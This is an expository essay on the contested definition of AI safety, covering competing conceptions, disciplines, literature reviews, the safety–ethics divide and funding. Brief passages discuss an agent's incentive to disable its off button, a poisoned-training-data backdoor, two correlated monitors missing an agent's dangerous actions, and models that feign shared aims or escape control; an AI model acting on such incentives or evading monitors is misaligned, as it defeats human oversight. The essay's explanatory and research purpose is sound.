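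They chose this baseline because much AI safety work borrows its methods from safety science, international engineering standards use it, and its meaning is fairly settled. They then identify two horizontal expansions, one to systemic injustice and the other to existential risk. Systemic injustice includes biased decisions about jobs and loans, and propaganda that undermines elections. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the government's definition of AI safety to include poor working conditions for people who help build AI systems.

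The vertical expansion concerns mental wellbeing. Researchers now test whether chatbots make people anxious, lonely or dependent, harms that would once have been too mild to count as safety problems. They do this partly because a chatbot adapts to each user, so something harmless to most people can badly affect a vulnerable one. *SURE* (2026), a framework for training chatbots, extends its definition of AI safety to include harmlessness on topics such as profanity and politics. It also forbids a chatbot to pretend that it has a body or relationships, and notes that some of its safety rules may be specific to South Korean values.

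A formal definition of AI safety can be broadened to cover any kind of harm. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs. If *Y* is the set of outputs the system can produce and *Z* is the set of prohibited outputs, the system satisfies the paper's first principle when *Y* ∩ *Z* = ∅, meaning that it cannot produce any prohibited output. A second principle requires the system to meet certain conditions while it runs, such as explaining its decisions or calling in a human when it is unsure. *Z* can contain false statements, insults, private data and instructions for terrorists. The notation is precise, but people who disagree about what counts as harm will also disagree about what belongs in *Z*.

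Their first principle also differs from the safety-science baseline because it allows no acceptable risk. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers and one in a million is on the prohibited list. Those 1,000 answers mean it fails the principle. A safety engineer would first ask what the answers were and how much damage they did. The engineer might accept a thousand mild insults but would not accept a thousand working recipes for nerve gas.

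#### Is existential risk really an expansion?

Fearnley and Habli's baseline treats existential risk as a recent addition, like algorithmic bias. But *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a 2021 thesis according to which "AI safety" had, until recently, been the usual term for technical work on existential risk. On that account, the field began with existential risk and later expanded to include bias. Both accounts can be true, because the first concerns how the word "safety" came to be applied to AI and the second concerns how the phrase "AI safety" has been used.

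A simpler objection is that the baseline already covers extinction caused by AI, since killing everyone would be the most severe possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply, in effect, that existential risk includes more than death, since people could survive and lose their freedom to shape their lives. This answers the objection for permanent disempowerment but not for extinction. Extinction differs from familiar harms because the evidence is speculative and engineers have no past failures from which to estimate its likelihood.

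Some safety engineers would limit both expansions. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines the subject as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He keeps physical and psychological harm at the centre, but thinks engineers should consider discrimination and threats to democracy where these bear on such harm, whether or not anyone calls them safety issues. He also criticises an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". By contrast, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, report that governments and researchers increasingly argue that preventing physical harm is necessary but not enough.

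#### What the wider meaning gains and costs

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the creep is good or bad overall, but they see two benefits. First, people who look for many kinds of harm are more likely to notice how they interact, for instance when a measure that prevents accidents also treats one group unfairly. Second, a wider meaning makes developers explain what they mean by "safe". Companies in the nuclear industry and elsewhere often have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safe" can mean several things, the company has to state which harms it has considered, how much risk remains, and for whom.

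One problem is that "safety" can be made to cover too much. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency that prevents workplace injuries to deal with discrimination and redundancies as well. Another problem is quarrelling within the field. Some people who work on reliable software don't want to be associated with longtermism or effective altruism, and some who work on extinction don't want their subject to be absorbed into ethics. Laws can also use conflicting definitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047, a Californian bill on very capable models, differ fundamentally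 on what a safe model is.

Leaving "safety" vague also helps companies that want to look responsible. Richard Ren and colleagues, whom Fearnley and Habli cite, use "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in a model's abilities as progress in safety. This is easier when safety includes accuracy, because more capable models are usually more accurate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that limiting safety to future catastrophes also allows safetywashing, because a company can talk earnestly about those while resisting rules on what it sells today. Safetywashing is possible under a wide or a narrow definition, but it is harder for a company that has to name the harm and the evidence.

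### Six cases under four definitions

The table applies each definition strictly. To count under the Safety or Catastrophic Conception, work must therefore be research, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording requires.

| Work | Two-sided definition | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a self-driving car crash | No | Yes | No | Yes |
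| Correcting a biased hiring model | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Stopping AI from helping with a bioweapon | Only if the AI is smarter than human | Yes | Yes for future models, unclear for present ones | Disputed |
| Interpretability research | If it carries over | If it aims to reduce harm | If it carries over | If it uses engineering methods |
| A campaign to pause AI | Probably | No | No | No |
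| The welfare of AI systems | If it is part of an excellent outcome | Depends on the wording | Only on a vast scale | No |

Self-driving cars show how engineers separate safety from doing what the user wants. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives two rules for such a car. The first is an ordinary requirement that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. The second is a safety requirement that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could be aligned with its passenger, in the common sense of the word, and still push a cyclist off the road. Khlaaf concludes that alignment isn't part of safety.

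Engineers disagree about how much safety requires. The car industry's usual standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look at Redefining Safety*, says a car meets this standard if it isn't dangerous enough to recall, and asks whether people would rather eat something "non-toxic" or something edible.

#### The biased hiring model

Whether bias is an engineering matter depends on whether the Engineering Conception restricts only the methods or also the harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as a restriction on methods, and those methods can handle bias. Khlaaf treats a language model's biased text as a hazard like any other. In her worked example, she rates its severity "critical", because it may lead to injury or to serious errors that affect many people, and its likelihood "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. But if the conception also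 limits harms to the traditional list of injury, damage to property and pollution, losing a job opportunity doesn't count.

#### Help with a bioweapon

This case separates two conditions that the Catastrophic Conception combines, catastrophic scale and future systems. A pandemic is catastrophic whether the model that helped design it came out last year or comes out in ten years, so strictly requiring future systems would have the strange result that the danger stops counting once it arrives. Most people who hold the Catastrophic Conception would presumably give up that requirement and still require catastrophic scale. The two-sided definition has a similar difficulty, because a model that knows a lot about virology but is very bad at other things isn't smarter than human.

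Safety engineers disagree about this case because they distinguish safety from security differently. Habli uses the usual criterion, intent, and so classes a terrorist's use of a chatbot as a security problem. Khlaaf uses the direction of harm, so that safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. By that test, the terrorist's attempt to get round the chatbot's safeguards is a security problem, and the pandemic that follows is a safety problem.

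A different view is that the chatbot is neither safe nor unsafe. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly, and concludes that only applications can be safe. Khlaaf's approach is partly similar. She wants developers to specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and says that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess it properly without one. The laptop comparison is weaker for an AI agent, which can choose actions its user never thought of. A smarter-than-human agent could also leave the conditions its developers had specified, and a list of approved uses would be little protection against that.

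#### Interpretability research

Under the Safety Conception, a paper tracing how a model adds two numbers counts as AI safety if the researcher hopes it will one day help catch deceptive AI, but not if she is simply curious. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the Catastrophic Conception, whether work counts can depend on a paragraph about future systems, but their own definition has a milder form of the same problem. They could avoid it by judging the aims of a whole line of research instead of one person's motives.

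Under the two-sided definition, the work counts if it will help people understand smarter-than-human systems. Nobody knows that in advance, so a fairer test is whether there is a reasonable case that it will. This test would also admit some research on self-driving cars, if it produced a method that worked for much more capable machines.

#### A campaign to pause AI

The two-sided definition covers "work", which can include organising a march. A pause of a few years that gave researchers time to solve alignment would serve both of the definition's aims. A campaign for a permanent ban would serve only the aim of avoiding disaster, so its place in the field is more doubtful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording covers research projects, which excludes the march but includes a study of how countries could check that nobody was cheating on a pause. That seems a sensible boundary for an academic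 discipline, but it is a strange one for people who care only about reducing harm, since the march might do more good than the study.

#### The welfare of AI systems

Suppose a future AI system can suffer, and a certain kind of training distresses it. Traditional safety engineers would have no category for this harm, because the system is neither a person nor part of the natural environment, and the training does not damage it as property. Under the two-sided definition, whether the distress counts as a safety problem depends on whether an outcome can be excellent when the machines in it are miserable. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the suffering would count only if it were on an enormous scale.

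Harding and Kirk-Giannini word the Safety Conception in two ways, which differ on whether a system's suffering during training would count. In their summary, AI safety research aims to reduce harms "caused by AI systems", which excludes this suffering because the system didn't cause it. Their more precise version covers harms from the "development and deployment" of AI systems, whoever suffers them. They already count harm to the workers who prepare training data, which also comes from the process of building a system rather than from the system itself. A project to make training less distressing for the model would therefore be AI safety research only under the precise version.

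## Which disciplines do the work

The two-sided definition calls AI safety interdisciplinary. Strictly, interdisciplinary work combines methods from several disciplines on one problem, so that each discipline changes how the others do their part. People often use the word more loosely, for any field whose members trained in different subjects. In multidisciplinary work, people from several disciplines work side by side and produce separate results. Suppose a city wants fewer deaths on a dangerous road. The work is multidisciplinary if an engineer redesigns a junction while a psychologist writes a leaflet about speeding. It becomes interdisciplinary if the psychologist finds that drivers speed up wherever the road looks wide, and the engineer narrows the road for that reason.

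Many problems in AI safety belong mainly to one discipline, and people can work on them without knowing much about the others.

### One problem from each discipline

Machine learning researchers try to build models that can flag their own unreliable answers. A program trained to tell harmless moles from skin cancer will also classify a photograph of a tattoo as one or the other. A simple remedy uses the probability that the program assigns to its answer. A clinic might accept an answer at 97% and send one at 55% to a doctor. This catches many mistakes, because models tend to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers, but a model can also assign a 97% probability to a tattoo being cancer.

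Philosophers and decision theorists ask what goals would lead a rational agent to let people switch it off. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if somebody presses the off button first. This goal gives it a reason to disable the button, and making the button sturdier wouldn't help much because the agent would still have that reason. Its designers could award points for being switched off, but with fewer than 10 it would still disable the button, and with more than 10 it would press the button itself. With exactly 10 it wouldn't care either way, so it would have no reason to repair a broken button. Nate Soares and three colleagues worked through this problem in 2015 without finding a fully satisfactory answer.

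Economists and game theorists study why companies take risks that none of them wants. Suppose two companies can each spend six months testing a new model or release it at once. If both test, each earns 50. If only one tests, it earns 10 and its rival earns 80. If neither tests, each earns 30, because an accident may frighten customers away from both. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 30 instead of 50. A fine of more than 30 for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice for both.

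Fines need laws that hold up in court. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and some legal scholars think it protects what AI models write. Salib, an American law professor, argues that it doesn't, because nobody communicates anything when a model produces text. He thinks effective safety laws must limit what models may output. If the courts ruled that the First Amendment protects this text, a law against models that explain how to make nerve gas would be much harder to defend. Political scientists work on problems that no court can settle, such as how rival states could check that each is keeping an agreement.

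Psychologists study when people trust a machine too much or too little. Suppose a model judges whether each of 1,000 scans shows a tumour and gets 950 right. A radiologist who accepts every answer passes on 50 errors. One who distrusts the model and reverses 200 of its answers at random corrects about 10 errors and adds about 190. An explanation would help if it made her doubt the model on the scans it got wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics looking for explanations of this sort.

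Security researchers assume somebody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker who slips a few pictures into a car's training data might teach it to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow sticker. The car could still pass a test on 10,000 ordinary signs, because the fault appears only when the attacker adds the sticker.

Safety engineers have long experience of combining imperfect safeguards. Suppose a company uses two programs to monitor an AI agent, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. But if the company built both on the same language model, they may miss the same actions. If half the actions that one program misses also get past the other, the pair misses one in 200. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they guard against it by building back-up systems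 to a different design.

### The case for social scientists

Other problems can't be divided up in this way. In their 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, noted that developers can teach a model human values by asking people questions and training the model on the answers. Those answers depend on what people know, how the question is worded and their biases, so the model can learn flaws in their judgment.

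Irving and Askell's main example was debate between two copies of a model, with a person picking the winner. They proposed experiments without any AI, because language models in 2019 were too weak to debate anything difficult. In these experiments, people who knew a subject would argue in front of a judge who didn't. Researchers could find out whether the truth tended to win, what sort of person judged well, and whether training improved the judges.

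The answers would affect how to build the machine. A system that rewarded winners would on balance reward honesty if judges chose the honest debater 60% of the time, but it would train persuasive liars if they did so only 40% of the time. Debate needs both computer science and psychology, because a computer scientist can't work out that percentage from the algorithm, and a psychologist wouldn't know which experiment to run without understanding the algorithm.

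In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute, where Irving had become chief scientist, took up the idea by launching the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It invited proposals from economists, game theorists, complexity theorists and cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers, and asked the cognitive scientists to study the biases and limits of people who supervise AI. Whether this produces interdisciplinary work depends on what happens after the grants. For example, a psychologist's paper on why supervisors get tired will change little unless people who design supervision methods read it.

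### What peer-reviewed research covers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines what AI safety researchers publish. It starts from an objection to the habit of treating the field as a project to prevent existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this habit puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

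They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, because these cover other disciplines as well as computer science. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed a word connected with a stage in a system's life, from design to removal, such as "model", "deploy", "online" or "delete". After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, starting from 11 influential papers and following the references.

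Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh next read titles and abstracts, then full texts. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, weren't clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

Software that groups words by how often they appear together found four clusters in the titles and abstracts. The largest contained words about motives and social concerns, such as trust, accountability, health and the assurance of safety. Another was about reinforcement learning under safety constraints, mostly in simulations. The third was about classifiers that must handle noisy data, and the last was about attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

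The review also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The table lists them from most to least common, with an example of each.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled training pictures make a classifier unreliable |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system has to do |
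| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot breaks a safety limit while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training ends |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites its own code or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk fall into the last and rarest type. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work that engineers already do on aircraft, medicines and power stations. They want researchers to stop defining the field by existential risk, not to stop studying it.

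The 383 papers lean heavily towards computer science. The most common contribution is an algorithm tested on data. About a tenth present theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. Purely philosophical papers form a separate category, on subjects such as value alignment and whether an AI could be a legal person. The review also found a split between theoretical papers, which mostly offer general frameworks and recommendations, and applied papers, which mostly present something built and tested without the guarantees of a proof. The work seems to be done more in parallel than jointly.

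This picture depends heavily on how the papers were chosen. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data. It could also miss a paper about models that deceive their overseers, because such a paper might contain none of the three safety words. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, so it missed nearly everything that followed the first wave of public concern about chatbots. It also left out most preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review, and every post on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about superintelligence do much of their arguing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge all of these limitations except the effect of the word "robust".

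Their later work suggests how much the gaps matter. For the 2026 paper, they added 1,397 papers, drawn largely from the websites of 35 research organisations such as Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, with a cut-off of July 2025. In the enlarged collection, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common type of risk. They had changed the categories slightly, so the comparison isn't exact, but a field's apparent concerns clearly depend on where one looks for papers.

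*AI Safety for Everyone* shows that much peer-reviewed work on safe AI has nothing to do with extinction. We can't infer from it what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about, because some of the engineers in the sample may never have called themselves that.

### A community outside the university

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the people whom the literature review mostly missed as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

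Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student society that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads papers on making them safer in her spare time. Eventually she notices that one community has influenced most of her big career decisions. To find out how such a community forms and lasts, Ahmed and her colleagues examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another because they both recruit people and produce the claims those people come to believe.

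This community tests claims differently than a university department does. An academic journal sends a paper to a few specialists, whose review may take a year. On a forum, hundreds of people can read an argument and vote on it within a day. Forecasters estimate the probability of events that have never happened, so nobody can check those estimates against a record. A prize can also reward arguments that change someone's mind. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that would greatly shift its estimates of the danger from AI.

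One advantage of these methods is that a reader who spots an error can point it out the same afternoon. Another is that a forecaster who says "25%" makes a more definite claim than one who says "a serious risk". The weakness is that the critics, voters and judges have often read the same books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* concludes that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

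In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said she wanted to know how ideas from a tightly knit group were reaching outsiders. They spread partly through money from the Future Fund, whose grants some computer science professors took to free themselves from a term's teaching, without asking what its founders hoped to achieve. The ideas also spread through friendship. People in effective altruism T-shirts told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

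The paper describes one community in detail and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it can't establish that AI safety is unusually closed. Other fields also have cliques and favoured funders. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included the paper, told Hendrix that computer science reviewers had discouraged discussion of power in earlier versions of some of the issue's articles. If they are right, mainstream computer science also keeps some arguments out.

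Ahmed's team and *AI Safety for Everyone* seem to disagree about whether longtermism is fundamental to AI safety, but they looked at different people. The engineers who publish on noisy data and the forum writers who forecast extinction both call their work AI safety, and the two groups may seldom meet.

### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration by co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 people. For each paper, they counted matches with a list of 114 safety terms and a list of 102 ethics terms. By this count, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609, or 9.5%,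 mixed the two.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% for ethics researchers'. Both are lower than the overall figure because each collaboration between the camps counts once against each camp but only once in the total.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side, which can't be quite right. They excluded anyone with a single paper, and 51% of the 4,564 people who remained had a mixed record. Two people who have written a paper together also can't belong exclusively to opposite sides, because the paper counts towards both their records. Any collaboration across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, who was presumably assigned to the side they lean towards. The result is still evidence of a gap between people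 with different leanings, but many of them have done some work on the other subject.

The study also reports that the connection between the two camps depends on a few people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration arises because some people write a great many papers, which would make them important links between any two groups.

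The share of pairs who can reach each other is a better sign of separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Connections between the two groups are therefore about a fifth less likely than chance would predict, which is noticeable but far from complete separation. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

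AI safety and AI ethics have more subjects in common than authors. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their set of 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They identified seven kinds of risk that researchers in both fields study, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of an AI system's decisions so that people can hold somebody accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. When the data a system receives changes after training, safety researchers ask whether its performance drops, and ethics researchers ask whether it becomes unfair to some people.

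Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often design a system with the help of the people it affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the ethics papers don't investigate. Each group could plausibly use the other's method. A hospital that monitored a model's written reasoning might catch it using a patient's postcode as a stand-in for race, and patients might think of dangers a safety team had overlooked.

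Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to score how similar in meaning the abstracts in the two collections were. The similarity rose over the years, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. The researchers warn that some of the rise may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more alike. One of the researchers assigned all the categories, from titles and abstracts alone, and they treated each collection as a separate field from the start. The study is good evidence that the fields share subjects, but weaker evidence that they are merging.

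By these figures, AI safety and AI ethics are related fields whose researchers mostly work separately. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the two should be one field, which would require many more people to work together than do now.

### Safety on whose terms?

The dispute between the two communities became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Bender later called talk of a "schism" ahistorical, and the two groups did have largely separate origins.

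That summer the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* (2023). They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

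A sociotechnical approach studies a machine together with the people and institutions around it. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as placing the risks of AI in the context of the broader systems to which AI belongs. For example, a benefits office might introduce a chatbot that answers 98% of questions correctly, and dismiss the staff who handled complaints. The chatbot may do well on every test, but people who get wrong answers now have nobody to turn to. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers, but the people who got them would still have no way to appeal.

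Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* lists the editorial first in its reading list and notes that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical approaches. Air accident investigators, for example, look at rosters and training as well as engines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI. Someone who has worked in a benefits office would probably see the problem with the chatbot before its programmers did.

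Some critics thought even a broader idea of safety was the wrong starting point. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that her speech still firmly based policy on "safe AI".

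Roytburg and Miller call the general complaint from the ethics side the "distraction argument", the claim that speculative risks take talent, money and attention away from people AI is already harming. They call the usual answer from engineers the "scoping argument", the claim that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right, but programmers often can't tell from it what to change in the model or its training.

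The scoping argument is fair to some recommendations but not to others. "Keep a person who can overturn the chatbot's decisions" is a specific instruction, though it is meant for the benefits office rather than the programmer. But the editorial's "only" is easy to misread. A sociotechnical approach has to include a technical part, and no appeals procedure would restrain a smarter-than-human system that had escaped human control. Institutions can help most with that danger beforehand, by deciding who may build such a system and what tests it must pass.

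Both sides have made some effort to work together. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes it as putting safety researchers in conversation with specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency. An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety left out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about the harm in question, but it left open what role these groups should play.

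In March 2025 Curtis, Iyer and colleagues went further and published a joint agenda. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledged that different priorities had led to conflict between the groups, but found considerable overlap in the outcomes the groups wanted. It proposed research that treats AI as part of a larger system of people and technology. Kirk-Giannini and David Krueger were both among the authors, so people with very different ideas of what AI safety covers could agree on what to study.

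The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024 with Stuart Russell as president, is an attempt to give the field a common organization. It held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit there. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, known for warning about extinction, and Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, known for their work on the harms of existing AI. The association ended the meeting with ten requests to lawmakers and others, including binding safety standards and more public money for research.

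Researchers who attend the same conference may still work on different problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the communities can attack each other, ignore each other, coexist separately, or look for joint problems while stating openly where they disagree. They favour the last approach, and name the association as a community that might bring the necessary people together. But they admit that confrontation is sometimes more useful, for example when a compromise would let a company water down a rule. Roytburg and Miller found that calls for papers, including the association's own, still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks, which is closer to coexistence. Their data stop in 2025, too early to show whether people who met in Paris have since written anything together.

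## How the definition affects research, funding and policy

Conference organisers who run separate tracks for safety and ethics have to decide where each paper goes. Funders and governments make similar decisions about money and laws, based partly on what they think the danger is.

### From the danger to the work

Suppose a company has a new model with extensive knowledge of viruses and can pay for one more team. Managers who fear that AI will be indifferent to people will want a team that can specify what the model should aim for and check what it has actually learned. Managers who fear misuse will want a team that screens customers, blocks questions about making a virus more infectious, and stops thieves from copying the model. If the managers mainly fear what AI will do to society, neither team helps much, because an obedient and well-guarded model can still put a million people out of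 work. Dealing with that requires institutions such as unemployment insurance, which a company can't set up by itself.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed different remedies for different dangers. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). For economic disruption, Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net.

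The danger people worry about is only fairly loosely linked to the work they choose, though. Interpretability research might reveal a model's hidden goal, but it might also show where the model stores its knowledge of nerve agents, so people with different fears can fund the same laboratory. And two people who worry equally about AI being indifferent to humans may choose different work because one expects superintelligence in three years and needs methods that work on today's models, while the other expects it in thirty and has time for theory.

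### Who works on what

A September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time posts at organisations working on AI safety, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 were technical, and 500 were in policy, forecasting, campaigning and similar work. In a separate count, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

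The table adds up both counts for some of the main areas. It leaves out the many technical staff listed under general headings in the first count.

| Area | Staff, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 657 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 100 | 55 |
| Attacks on models and defences against them | 21 | 584 |
| Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 11 | 9 |
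| Theory of rational agents | 8 | 27 |
| Policy, governance, forecasting and campaigning | 489 | 34 |

The staff figures are rough because the count puts each organisation under a single heading. All 40 people it lists at Anthropic are under interpretability, for example, although the company does many other kinds of safety work. The paper figures are skewed towards the topics that machine learning conferences tend to publish, which don't include much policy.

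People who fear indifferent AI would be pleased to see so much interpretability research but might worry about how few people work on control. Many of the people in the last row work on treaties and testing rules meant to prevent extinction, and rather few work on wages, so we can't infer from that row that nearly half the field fears social change.

Spending on safety is harder to count because companies don't usually publish it. The acknowledgements in the conference papers give some idea of who pays for outside research. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 safety papers. The next most common charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. When one funder is this prominent, its definition of safety can influence what outside researchers study. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical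 safety research and listed 21 areas of interest. The list included ways round a model's safeguards, models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and interpretability, but not biased hiring programs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a wider scope. Bengio and colleagues group the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories: malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic effects (on jobs and human autonomy). Loss of control is one of these eight topics, and the only one mainly about machines pursuing their own goals. A minister who learned about AI safety from this report would understand the field very differently from one who learned about it from MIRI.

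### Did the definition cause the priorities?

A funder who fears indifferent AI and pays for interpretability research may not have chosen that research because of the fear. The funder may have hired an interpretability researcher first and then adopted her view of the danger. Good evidence that a definition caused a priority would be people changing their definition, while all else stayed the same, and then changing what they work on.

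The *International AI Safety Report* comes fairly close to showing an effect of the definition. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope for 2026, they dropped subjects such as bias and privacy. That changed what the report covered, but it doesn't follow that any ministry or laboratory then spent less on bias.

When the government removed bias from the British institute's remit in February 2025, the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. It is unclear whether the new remit led to the new team or ministers wanted both for the same political reasons.

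Safety's share of conference papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The growth was probably due to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 rather than to a change in definition. Researchers now had capable models to experiment on, and companies had customers who were trying to misuse them.

Specialist safety organisations and funders, which have the strongest views about the definition, are tied to a shrinking share of safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known tie to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or about 16%. Some ties go unnoticed, but probably not enough to change the trend. The specialists may still have influenced newcomers through their writing, which acknowledgements wouldn't show.

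### How work comes to be called safety work

Often somebody applies the label afterwards. The staff count started from a list of organisations, so it missed people who do safety research at a university without using the name. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, objected that the count listed 10 technical staff for the group when it had about 18. Someone at a Cambridge research centre complained that his centre's figure was too high. The count listed 25 people there, and he thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, since the rest studied AI ethics and the humanities. Both objections seem fair, but the second depends on a narrow definition, because some of the ethicists would count under the Safety Conception.

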